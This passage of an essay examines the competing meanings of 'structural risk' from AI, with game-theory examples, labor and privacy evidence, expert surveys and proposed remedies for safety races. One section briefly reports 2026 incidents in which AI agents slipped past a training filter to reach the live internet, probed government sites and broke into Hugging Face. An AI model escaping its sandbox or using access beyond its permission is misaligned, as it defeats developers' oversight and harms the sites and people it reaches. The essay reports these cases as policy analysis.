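When rivals fill the gap, the risk does not fall even if there are only two developers. This is much closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe seem to have meant, because the situation itself replaces whoever withdraws. If p is one developer's risk and r is the fraction of it that rivals take on, then for small risks the total falls by about:

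p(1 − r)

One developer's withdrawal removes its whole share of the danger if r is 0 and none of it if r is 1. The fraction could exceed 1 if rivals hurried to exploit the opening, or be negative if they took the withdrawal as a warning and slowed down too. A researcher who finds that removing one developer barely reduces the risk still has to find out whether this is because r is high or because there are many developers. If r is high, the remedy has to cover all developers or reduce what they gain by filling the gap. If r is low, persuading developers one at a time would work, though slowly.

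Averages can also hide one reckless developer. Suppose one of the ten has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and the other nine have 0.5 percent each. The total is then about 9.2 percent, nearly the same as before, but stopping the reckless one would cut it to 4.4 percent if nobody replaced it. That risk would not be structural by the one-agent test, even though the number of companies is the same in both cases.

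### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Estimating r for real AI companies would require one of them to stop while the others were free to continue. OpenAI came close to providing such a case. On September 20, 2026, one of its agents found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet during training, and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools.

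OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. But *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story on KQED, says the company decided on Friday, September 25, to halt development, hours after it disclosed other incidents involving government websites. Much of the work may therefore have stopped for only about six days.

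AI companies rarely publish what they are training from week to week, so it is hard to know what OpenAI's rivals did during those days. More is known about the surrounding months. OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Anthropic said that August that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in a new report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies were in similar positions but took different public stances, and Waltz thought a theory of structure could not explain that kind of difference.

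The difference looked smaller a few weeks later. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In November the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was not a response to any particular security incident, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

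This sequence does not prove that one company's restraint spreads to others. Anthropic disclosed its first pause before OpenAI's September pause began, so it was not copying OpenAI's pause. OpenAI's example may have influenced Anthropic's November delay, but the two companies also faced similar technical problems and similar public alarm, and either could have produced the same decision. The evidence does count against the idea that rivals always speed up when one company slows down, but it is not enough to determine a value for r.

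The pause is more informative about choices. OpenAI said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed a TechCrunch story. If so, the company stopped despite the pressure to continue, and its managers still had a choice, at least for a few days. Landymore similarly implied that Altman could act on his own worries about the speed of AI, remarking sarcastically, "If only there was someone who could do something about it."

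Altman would presumably reply that he can slow OpenAI but not the industry. At a staff meeting, he had already raised the idea of a pause coordinated with rival companies, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by the leading labs, combined with government measures that change their incentives. These statements show that OpenAI's leaders publicly endorse an outcome claim, but they are poor evidence that the claim is true, because a company that has slowed down benefits if its competitors have to slow down too.

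So short a pause would have had little direct effect in any case. If OpenAI had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, spread evenly over the days, stopping everything for 11 days would lower the total risk by about 0.03 percentage points, even if no rival filled the gap. Repairing the filter could matter more. If the repair and the extra testing cut OpenAI's yearly risk by a fifth, the total risk would fall by 0.2 percentage points, and the improvement would last after training resumed. Rivals would not cancel out this improvement by carrying on as before, but they might if the new safeguards slowed OpenAI enough for them to take over some of its work.

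A pause of a week or two also cannot show what would follow a long one. A rival can do little with an unexpected week, because OpenAI's customers have contracts and its engineers expect work to start again soon. Over a year, the rival could hire those engineers, win those customers and rent the computers that OpenAI no longer needed. So r could be close to 0 for a short pause and close to 1 for a long one.

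## Which meaning AI governance writers had in mind

Writers on AI governance rarely name a theory when they call a risk structural, but their definitions, examples and citations give a good idea of what they mean. The fullest evidence from either of the term's originators is the opening chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, "AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses", which Dafoe wrote in May 2022.

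### Four meanings in one chapter

Dafoe writes that international relations scholars regard anarchy as the "enduring structural condition" of great powers, which is close to Waltz's usage. A few pages earlier, he defines institutions as "social structures which shape behavior" and cites North. He uses "structural risk" for the danger that arises when racing competitors cut corners on safety, and cites the Lawfare article. He also uses "market structure" in the industrial organization sense when explaining why a few firms tend to dominate digital services. No strict definition covers all four uses. Waltz's would exclude at least the last two, along with any institution that leaves states without a common authority.

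Dafoe also uses North's concept of institutions loosely. He counts organizations and legislatures as institutions, whereas North treated organizations as players under the rules. This matters little for Dafoe's purpose, because he wants to know what shapes behavior, and a regulatory agency does that whether or not it is called an institution.

Dafoe's method is more consistent than his vocabulary. He starts from externalities, which are the effects of one party's actions on others, and asks what kind of institution would make each party take them into account. The main externality of self-driving cars is their effect on other road users, and traffic safety agencies already exist to deal with it. For rival great powers, the institution might have to be global, and no existing authority could create it. In his account, anarchy mainly explains why this remedy is so hard to achieve, though it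 also makes states insecure.

Dafoe also compares AI with nuclear weapons, which great powers built under anarchy. Once a country has enough warheads to retaliate after an attack, more add little. He thinks this is why China kept fewer than 300 for nearly six decades. With AI, each improvement may continue to bring an advantage, so rivals would have more reason to keep racing. He calls this a steep "strategic gradient". Payoffs can explain this difference between the two cases, which anarchy cannot explain because it is common to both.

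Dafoe's discussion of "value erosion" is more realist. In this process, competitors gradually sacrifice anything that does not help them win, which over a long period resembles Waltz's mechanism of selection. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a related framework, "Anarchy as Architect", which Dafoe developed with two co-authors. The framework treats anarchy as a competitive filter that limits which kinds of institutions can survive.

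Dafoe considers the objection that people have become richer and freer over two centuries of intense competition. He replies that industrial economies needed educated, free workers, so countries gained power by having them. If AI replaces those workers, the same competition could reward governments that neglect their people. Waltz could accept much of this argument, but he would place the new technology at the unit level.

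The chapter also departs from the one-agent test. Dafoe thinks that when a state drops out of a race, its rival may become more ambitious and offset part of the reduction in risk, but that the total risk usually still falls. He therefore seems to call a race structural because of the incentives behind it, even when one actor's restraint would help.

### Structure as incentives

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone use "structure" more narrowly, to mean only incentives. They took many of their points from Zwetsloot's talk, so their reading is probably close to his. One of their examples, that AI may increase the "payoffs" from building surveillance systems, uses a term from game theory. They do not mention Waltz, North or any other theorist of social structure.

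They treated structure as a perspective, so a risk can have structural causes and still be an accident or misuse. If researchers who want publications and prestige release a powerful language model, and someone uses it to spread false news, that is misuse, but incentives help explain why the model was available. The Uber crash was an accident and, on their account, also a result of incentives.

The overlap also explains why they object to asking what share of AI risk is structural. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident this year. Removing competitive pressure would lower the chance to 2 percent, eliminating 80 percent of the risk. Hiring better engineers would instead lower it to 3 percent, eliminating 70 percent. The shares add up to 150 percent because many of the accidents require both pressure and a mistake.

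They did allow for a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warned that its boundaries would be vague. They also described two groups of their own. One is AI risks with structural causes, such as a rushed release. The other is risks that hardly seem to be about AI, such as nuclear war, but that AI makes worse by changing incentives. In a later comment, the post's author wrote that such categories mostly add "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three.

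### Whether a structural risk can be someone's fault

David Krueger, an AI researcher, recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer but went against its advice in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* by estimating that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly because they would not bear all of the harm themselves. To him, calling this an "accident" seemed to excuse the companies, while calling it "misuse" made them sound like villains who wanted to destroy the world.

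People can therefore still be to blame for structural risks in Krueger's sense. His post includes a slide on the law's degrees of culpability, which run from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident. A company that knows its model might cause a disaster and releases it anyway is reckless, even if it hopes no disaster happens and its competitors would do the same.

Rohin Shah took "structural" to imply that nobody in particular was in the wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point about rhetoric, but he worried that calling such disasters accidents would lead people to ask developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

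The two men disagreed mainly about connotations, but the choice of meaning affects policy. If structural risks are nobody's fault, it seems unfair to punish a company for one. On Krueger's view, legal liability could be one of the best remedies, since it would make companies pay for harm that others now bear. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also listed liability among the ways governments can change structural pressures.

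Dafoe's own position on blame was somewhat closer to Shah's. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* reports that he compared AI, as a general-purpose technology, to the combustion engine. The harms he had in mind included urban sprawl and climate change, which are hard to blame on any single person or group. That is compatible with many people sharing the blame.

The comments also show how the word "structural" spread. Scott Emmons asked where it came from, because the related work he knew used "systemic", as in system safety. Another reader had learned it from the Lawfare article, which was on the reading list of an AI safety course. Nobody in the exchange mentioned Waltz or North.

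### Google DeepMind's definition

Shah and Emmons both co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper. Its phrase "no single agent is at fault" adds Shah's view of blame to the one-agent test. Krueger could accept this wording if it means that several agents share the fault, but if it means that nobody is to blame, it excludes the reckless companies he was most worried about.

The diagram that contains this phrase lists the main driver of structural risk as "Incentives, culture, etc.", which already goes beyond game theory. A later section, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe, widens the term further by attributing structural risks to the way society is organized, complex interactions and "individual human proclivities". But their article had contrasted structure with agency, and a person's inclinations would normally belong to agency.

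The paper's examples are equally varied and include AI companions that distract people from real friendships, a lost sense of achievement when machines do most of the work, governments that gradually lose control to AI, and the moral problem of how to treat conscious machines. Incentives could contribute to any of these, but a person might prefer an AI companion even without pressure from competitors. Nobody intends any of these problems, and they all develop slowly.

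The requirement that the cause be slow is hard to apply to the nuclear example from 2019. Better sensors might make submarines vulnerable over ten years, and the resulting crisis might last ten hours. The example meets the requirement if the cause is the growing vulnerability, but not if it is a leader's decision to fire first.

Shah and colleagues also discuss competition under "mistakes", their heading for harm that an AI system causes without realizing it. They note that armies under strong competitive pressure might deploy AI despite the risk of a severe mistake. Bob Work's concern about autonomous weapons, one of the original examples of structure, would fit under this heading. Shah and colleagues say their four areas overlap and are "not a categorization", so they could also count this case as structural.

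### How a perspective became a category

The change began in the Lawfare article, where Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced structure as a perspective but referred in their closing paragraph to "structural risks", as if these could be listed. Nine months later, *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) called for a "structural approach" to understanding "systemic risks", which it defined as risks that come from neither accidents nor malicious use. The approach was still a perspective, but it now had its own set of risks to study. This definition would exclude the Uber crash if one regarded it as an accident, although the Lawfare article had used the crash to show why accidents need a structural explanation.

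Later definitions kept less of the original idea. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* defines structural risks by how an AI system shapes its environment in harmful ways. This definition covers AI's effect on structure but leaves out structure's effect on AI, such as competition leading a company to skip a test.

Treating structural risk as a category has practical advantages. A teacher can give it a week in a course, and a funder can ask how many people work on it. A harm that is neither an accident nor misuse is easy to forget if it has no name. The category probably drew more attention to lost jobs, monopolies and unstable nuclear deterrence than asking people to think about incentives would have.

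It also let organizations set structural risks aside. Shah and colleagues leave them out of their paper because each may need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that one developer cannot create. This is a reasonable limit for a technical paper. But a structural perspective is much harder to set aside, because someone who takes it would also ask how competition affects the paper's remedies for misuse and misalignment. For example, a company might weaken a safeguard against hackers if the safeguard made its model slower than a rival's.

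*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) combines the two approaches. It lists systemic risks as a third category alongside misuse and misalignment, but treats races between developers as a "risk amplifier" that makes all three more likely.

### Uses in 2026

In 2026, writers were still using "structural" in most of these senses. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for how AI models behave in strategic situations, uses the word in a game-theoretic sense. Its "structural problem" is that competent, well-intentioned agents can still produce a disaster together. It represents such situations as two-player games in which each player has two choices. Citing North, it argues that human societies developed treaties, contracts and regulators to deal with the problem, while AI systems usually lack them.

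*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) starts from institutions instead. In its scheme, an organization that follows market logic carries the structural risk of market failure, and one that follows state logic carries the risk of surveillance and authoritarian control. The danger depends on which institution shapes the technology, so it can arise without a race.

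Other authors mean something closer to tight coupling. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 software tools for AI agents and found that tools for taking action, rather than reading or analyzing, rose from 27 to 65 percent of usage in 16 months. Stein warns of structural risks such as an "agent bank run", in which many agents withdraw money at once, though he says these risks are still mostly theoretical.

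A bank run by AI agents could have two causes. If the agents withdraw money together because they share the same training, banks could reduce the danger by requiring a variety of models. If each agent withdraws because it expects the others to empty the bank first, variety may not help, but deposit insurance would remove the reason to hurry. Stein emphasizes similar training and speed, so his meaning is closer to the first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, explicitly separates the two causes by attributing the risks of systems with many agents to incentives "and/or the structure" of those systems. It therefore doesn't count incentives as part of structure, whereas Clarke and Whittlestone had said that structure consisted entirely of incentives.

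Writers who use "structure" in Waltz's sense usually say so. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites his 1979 book in a study of AI models that play the leaders of rival states in nuclear crises. Different models behaved very differently in the same position, which the study presents as evidence against structural realism. However, Waltz confined his theory to outcomes, so these differences in behavior are compatible with it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) draws instead on Susan Strange, another theorist of international relations, who defined "structural power" as the ability to shape the conditions under which others have to act. In this sense, a company that controls how others obtain computing power has structural power even if the number of great powers stays the same.

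Iluobe and Selvan (2026) use "structural" most loosely, in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of how African governments discuss AI. They divide AI safety into "proximate" risks, which are near-term and fairly manageable, and "structural" risks, which are longer-term and harder to manage. They say the structural category follows Zwetsloot and Dafoe, but it includes AI systems with goals that conflict with human welfare, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe would probably have treated as an accident risk. Iluobe and Selvan's proximate category includes lost jobs and threats to privacy, which both appear in the Lawfare article as examples of structural harm.

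This affects Iluobe and Selvan's results. They conclude that African governments pay little attention to structural safety, but they also report that Kenya's AI strategy discusses lost jobs and the power of technology platforms, which would count as attention to structure under the 2019 meaning. They may still be right that governments neglect the most advanced AI, but that finding concerns time and severity rather than incentives.

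### Three readings of the original idea

Zwetsloot and Dafoe seem to have meant "structure" mainly in the game-theoretic sense, with institutions as the remedy. In their article, they ask about private gain and winner-take-all competition, which are questions about payoffs. In his chapter, Dafoe uses models of contests and proposes changing "the rules of the game" so that racers account for the risks they impose on others. Clarke and Whittlestone, who drew on Zwetsloot, reduced structure to incentives.

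This reading has limits, because meeting the one-agent test is not the same as being in equilibrium. If neither of two equally dangerous companies would gain by quitting a race on its own, the race has a structural cause in the game theorists' sense. Yet if one did quit and the other did not take over its work, the risk would fall by about half. Some of the article's economic examples also don't require rivals, since even a monopolist would replace workers with machines if the machines were cheaper.

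Realism explains less of the evidence. It fits the article's concern about the lack of an authority above states and Dafoe's remark that "the logic of security competition relentlessly bears down" on efforts to restrain military AI. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe also applied the idea of structure to engineers at Uber, who worked under courts and regulators, and they thought a new technology could change structure, which Waltz denied. Dafoe also cites Fearon's 1995 article, which argued that anarchy does not by itself explain why states fight instead of making a deal. His long list of references includes neither Waltz nor Jervis, but this is weaker evidence because political scientists often mention anarchy without citing anyone.

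The last possibility is that Zwetsloot and Dafoe deliberately chose a loose umbrella term. They credited the word to social scientists in general and wanted historians and social scientists of many kinds to join the discussion. A narrow definition would have put some of them off. Their examples of bad outcomes that can occur without anyone wanting them were climate change, segregation and war, and no single theory of structure covers all three. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda was similarly broad, defining transformative AI by "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". But a short article for a general audience has little room for definitions anyway, and neither author seems to have explained the choice.

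The best reading combines the first and the last, treating "structure" as a loose term with incentives at its center. Zwetsloot and Dafoe almost certainly did not adopt Waltz's definition, because several of their main examples contradict it. Incentives probably mattered most to them, since the word is in their definition and in the reading that came from Zwetsloot's talk. It is plausible, but only a guess, that they kept the term vague on purpose. Later authors who cite them may mean something else entirely, as Iluobe and Selvan do, so a citation of the Lawfare article is weak evidence of what "structural" means in a given text.

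## Which AI harms count as structural under each meaning

When a writer calls an AI harm structural, readers therefore need to know which sense the writer means. The table applies six meanings of "structure" to seven harms that writers often call structural. "Yes" means that structure in the given sense is a main cause of the harm, or is the harm itself. "Partly" means it contributes to the harm or causes only some versions of it.

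| | Waltz | Offense and defense | Payoffs | Institutions | Market structure | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable nuclear forces** | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| **Safety race between AI companies** | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Race between the United States and China** | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| **Concentration of the AI industry** | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
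| **Displacement of workers** | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| **Loss of privacy** | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| **Gradual loss of human influence** | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Under Waltz's definition, an AI race between the United States and China is structural because they have no authority above them. A race between two companies in California is not, even though a game theorist could describe it with the same payoffs, because a government could order both to slow down. Offense-defense theory only partly covers the race between states, since they might compete for wealth or prestige even if AI gave an attacker no advantage.

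Theorists disagree about whether nuclear technology is part of structure. Better sensors change the reward for striking first, and offense-defense theorists and game theorists treat that reward as structural, but Waltz did not. Coupling also matters, because a short warning time leaves little chance to discover that an alarm is false.

Concentration is part of market structure by definition. Game theory helps to explain it when rivals' escalating spending keeps newcomers out, but a company can also grow large by charging less. Coupling is relevant if thousands of customers depend on one model and lose access to it at the same time.

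Only payoffs and institutions apply at least partly to all seven harms. This breadth makes them useful, but they are also easy to satisfy, since an analyst can describe almost any choice in terms of payoffs and imagine a rule that would have prevented almost any harm. Fewer harms count as structural in Waltz's sense, so it is more informative when one does. The last three harms in the table don't belong to any one of these theories in particular, so they need a fuller account.

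### Displacement of workers

An employer has a reason to replace a worker when software does the same work for less. Early evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment by workers' age and their occupation's exposure to generative AI. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13 percent relative to the least exposed ones. The comparison controlled for changes that affected everyone at the same employer, such as a hiring freeze. Older workers in the exposed occupations saw no such decline.

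In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much less in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They detected no average effect on either and ruled out effects larger than about 2 percent. Both studies could be right, because the Danish surveys sampled people who already had jobs and are therefore a poor guide to graduates whom nobody hired. Neither study covers the AI agents of 2026, which can do much longer tasks without help.

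In the game theorists' sense, a fall in employment has a structural cause only if employers are in a situation that none of them could improve alone. Suppose ten companies sell their products to one another's workers. A company that replaces its staff saves 5, but the lost wages reduce total spending by 8, spread evenly over all ten companies. Its own sales fall by only 0.8, so it automates. Once all ten have done so, each has saved 5 and lost 8, which leaves it 3 worse off than if none had automated. A company that held back alone would have saved nothing and still lost 7.2.

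This prisoner's dilemma depends on what the owners do with the savings. If they buy houses or data centers, total spending may hardly fall. The companies then gain while the workers lose, so no employer has a reason to want a collective agreement. The harm to workers is just as real, but it comes from who owns the machines, and a payoff table for employers doesn't include it.

Institutions also affect the decision. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labor at more than 25 percent and software and equipment at about 5 percent. Suppose a worker would do a job for $100 after tax and a software company would do it for $120. At rates of 25 and 5 percent, the employer pays $133 for the worker and $126 for the software, so the worker loses a job they would have kept if both were taxed at the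 same rate. But if the software company charged $20, no plausible change in tax rates would make the worker cheaper. Tax rules therefore explain some of the displacement when the two costs are close, and they will explain less as AI gets cheaper.

Displacement can also harm people who keep their jobs. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of risks from earlier publications, points out that workers who fear replacement may accept lower pay and worse conditions. Whether they have to depends partly on market structure. If a hospital uses the threat of automation to cut wages, a nurse can leave for another hospital in a city that has ten, but may have to accept the cut in a town that has only one.

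### Loss of privacy

Slattery and colleagues warn that "privacy" can refer to very different risks. A model may leak personal details from its training data, which is mostly a fault for engineers to fix. A person may also lose privacy to government or company surveillance, even if every system works as intended. This second risk is closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structural risk, and it arises mainly because surveillance has become cheaper.

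Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated part of this fall in cost in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014). American police spent about $275 an hour, by their estimate, to follow a car secretly with a team of officers, and about 36 cents an hour to track it for four weeks with a GPS device. At the old price, police could afford to follow only a few serious suspects. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker, writing that before computers the greatest protections of privacy had been practical, not legal.

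A tracker records where people go, but someone still has to interpret the records. AI makes that cheaper too. To monitor an hour of conversation a day from each of a million people, a government would have to pay analysts $30 million a day, at $30 an hour. An hour of conversation contains roughly 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. At the 2024 price of 7 cents per million tokens for a basic model, software could read all the transcripts for about $840 a day, plus the cost of transcription. The software would make mistakes, but the government could use it to choose whom the analysts should listen to.

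The institutional meaning best fits the harm from cheaper surveillance. Many legal systems left some kinds of surveillance unregulated because they were too expensive to do on a large scale. When the cost falls, people lose the protection that the expense gave them, even though the law hasn't changed. A warrant requirement could restore some of that protection by making each act of surveillance take more of officials' time.

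In *Too Much Data* (2022), Acemoglu and three co-authors showed that people can sell their data too cheaply because each person's data also reveals something about others. Suppose an app pays each user 3 for their data, and a fully exposed user loses privacy worth 5. If nobody else shares, a user who shares has a net loss of 2, so nobody wants to start. But if everyone else shares, the company can already infer enough about the last user that she loses 4 without sharing anything. Sharing then loses her only 1 more, so she accepts the 3. Everyone ends up with a net loss of 2, yet anyone who withdrew alone would lose 4. In game theory this is a stag hunt, because no user gains by changing their choice alone, whether everyone shares or nobody does.

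A dictator who monitors critics is not in such a trap. He gains from surveillance regardless of what other rulers do, so it would be misleading to call the harm structural in the game theorists' sense. Market structure also explains only some cases. Users of a dominant service may have to accept whatever data it collects, but a market with many competing data brokers can also erode privacy.

### Gradual loss of human influence

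Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, among them David Krueger, made the fullest case for this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The paper starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. According to the summary in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, people's power to strike, stop buying or vote may count for less as AI substitutes for human labor, thought and consent. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* does not require a sudden leap in AI or a system that plots to seize power.

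Suppose workers produce 60 percent of a country's output. A general strike could cost the government most of its tax revenue, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. If AI comes to produce 95 percent of the output, a general strike would threaten only the remaining 5 percent. The government could also order obedient drones to fire on the strikers, an order that soldiers could refuse.

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people who lose influence in one area find it harder to keep influence in the others. Companies that depend less on workers can use their profits to lobby for laws that favor automation. Governments that depend less on taxes from wages have less reason to resist, and media produced by AI may persuade voters that the change is in their interest. Any company or government that insisted on slower human decisions would risk falling behind. They conclude that people could permanently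 lose the ability to influence their future without anyone intending it.

In a comment on the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this would happen if developers could easily make each AI system do what its designers intended. He worried more about small groups using AI to seize power. His doubt resembles the objection to Andrew Critch's production web that loyal AI systems would warn people in time. Paul Christiano had made a related argument in 2019, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. He claimed that people with equally good AI could usually copy any plan an AI with alien goals might use to gain influence, and so keep their share.

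Under Christiano's argument, people keep influence in proportion to what they already have. An investor with a billion dollars could copy the best strategy and remain influential, but someone whose only important asset is the ability to work would have little left to invest once that ability lost its value. Loyal AI would not be enough to protect such people, because a tax ministry's system would be loyal to the ministry. Citizens would need either a share of the wealth or a government that continued to answer to them.

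Both are possible. Political scientists have observed that governments that live on oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens, which supports Kulveit's argument. But Norway had a well-established democracy before it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of the government and the oil fund. The question is whether voters can secure similar arrangements for AI while governments still need them. Greenblatt's objection weakens the claim that people would fail to notice the danger, but it is less effective against the claim that those who noticed would lack the power to act.

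The argument fits both the payoff and institutional meanings of structure, since competing organizations give up human control and the rules that once protected people become less effective. Waltz's theory covers the pressure on states that fear losing to more automated rivals, but not a company's decision to replace its managers. Coupling could make the loss of control harder to reverse. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expected society to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that people could not turn them off to look for the fault.

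### What each meaning recommends for a safety race

Suppose two AI companies are each about to cut three months of testing because they expect the other to do so. For a follower of Waltz, the remedy depends on whether the companies are in the same country. If they are, their government can stop them. If one is American and the other Chinese, ending the race for good would require an authority above both states, which Waltz thought great powers would resist. Balancing might keep either state from dominating the other, but it would speed up the race.

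One remedy based on offense-defense theory would be to give defenders early access to models that repair security flaws, so that a hasty release would do less damage through cyberattacks. But both companies would still have the same reason to hurry, and better repairs would offer little protection against a model that escaped its developer's control in some other way.

A game theorist would try to change what the companies gain by cutting tests. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company got 4 for racing alone, 3 if both held back, 1 if both raced, and 0 for holding back alone. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching a company that cuts tests, a fine of more than 4 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. If they have a one-in-two chance, a fine of more than 2 is enough.

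Such a fine works only if the company can pay it. A fine of 10 would bankrupt a startup worth 3, so it deters the startup no more than a fine of 3 would. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would charge a careless company more before anything went wrong.

An institutional economist would ask who writes the rule, who inspects and why the inspectors would do their job. One participant in the survey of 272 experts proposed that developers form a mutual insurance company, owned by the companies it insures. The developers would set minimum standards, pay for joint safety research and police one another, since all of them would suffer from the public reaction to an AI accident like Three Mile Island. The participant thought this needed only a little coordination and perhaps mild government encouragement, but was less certain about races between countries. The proposal gives each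 company a reason to inspect its rivals, but it also lets them agree on lenient standards, so outsiders would need to check the insurer.

Competition policy involves a trade-off, since having fewer companies would reduce the pressure to rush but leave customers with fewer alternatives. It also determines whether the companies may legally agree on a testing period.

A safety engineer would add slack, for example by having the companies release a model to a few thousand users before offering it to everyone, and keep the old version ready in case the new one failed. That could contain an accident whatever its cause. But the companies might cut the trial release short for the same reason they cut the tests.

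An enforced rule that changes the payoffs is the most direct remedy for a race inside one country. Defensive technology and slack are still worth having, since inspectors will miss some violations. Between countries, defensive technology may come first, because a government can strengthen its own defenses without waiting for its rival to agree.

### How the definition changes the count

Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted most of them into 24 categories, none of which is called structural. The share of the listed risks that is structural therefore depends largely on which categories the reader counts as structural.

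| Meaning of "structural" | Closest categories in the repository | Share of listed risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Waltz** | Part of competitive dynamics | At most about 1% |
| **Offense and defense** | None | No figure |
| **Payoffs** | Competitive dynamics | 1% |
| **Institutions** | Governance failure | 4% |
| **Market structure** | Power centralization | 4% |
| **Coupling** | Part of multi-agent risks | At most about 3% |
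| **A loose umbrella term** | All of the above, plus inequality and jobs, privacy, and loss of human agency | About 24% |

Even these matches are rough, since multi-agent risks can come from incentives as well as from coupling. Privacy appears in 56 percent of the documents, competitive dynamics in 21 percent and multi-agent risks in 7 percent, but these shares measure how often writers list a risk, not how dangerous it is.

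The repository also sorts risks by cause, which makes structural causes hard to see. It attributes 38 percent of the risks to human decisions and 42 percent to the decisions or actions of AI systems. The remaining 20 percent involve both or are unclear. If a company skips a test because its rival did, the human decision is the obvious cause to record. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had complained about this habit of stopping at the last step in the causal chain. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme simplifies risks that arise from interactions.

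*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the same 24 categories to find out which risks experts consider most serious. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. It had three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, included more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or comparable damage to rights and democracy.

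If governments and companies took no new measures, competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Power centralization followed at 3.47. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and power centralization 18.0 percent. These differences are too small to support a firm ranking. The margins of error overlap widely, and only 68 of the 272 participants claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and 80 in power centralization.

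Merging the two categories under the name "structural risk" could change the ranking even if nobody's opinion changed. If the averages are right, the chance that at least one of the two causes a catastrophe is between 18.0 and 34.6 percent, depending on how often the same event would count under both. Dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 percent, could rank above the merged category or far below it. The overlap is probably large. A race might lead a company to release a model with dangerous capabilities, and an expert could reasonably count the disaster under either heading.

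How the question was asked also affected participants' priorities. When all the participants chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 percent included power centralization, making it the second most common choice. Competitive dynamics was not in the top five.

A merged category would also hide a difference in the experts' estimates. They thought practical, affordable measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics to 7 percent, but the chance from power centralization only to 11 percent. This may be because rules can slow a race more easily than they can take power from those who already have it. But the survey did not specify the measures, so participants may have imagined different ones.

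Inequality and unemployment also remained at 11 percent. This figure is hard to compare with the 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, because the threshold counts losses without subtracting gains. One participant noted that the threshold would be met if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

### One broad term or several precise ones

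Justin, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a good case for keeping the broad term. He compares AI to petroleum, which led to rising seas, aggressive oil states, microplastics and dirty city air, though no one person was to blame. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons worried that Britain would run out of coal, but he did not foresee what might happen if the world kept burning fossil fuels. Justin fears that people who study only misuse and misaligned AI are making a similar mistake by concentrating on the first problem and neglecting the ones that could follow. He wants researchers to track a few important AI capabilities and study their possible effects early, much as climate scientists do with emissions.

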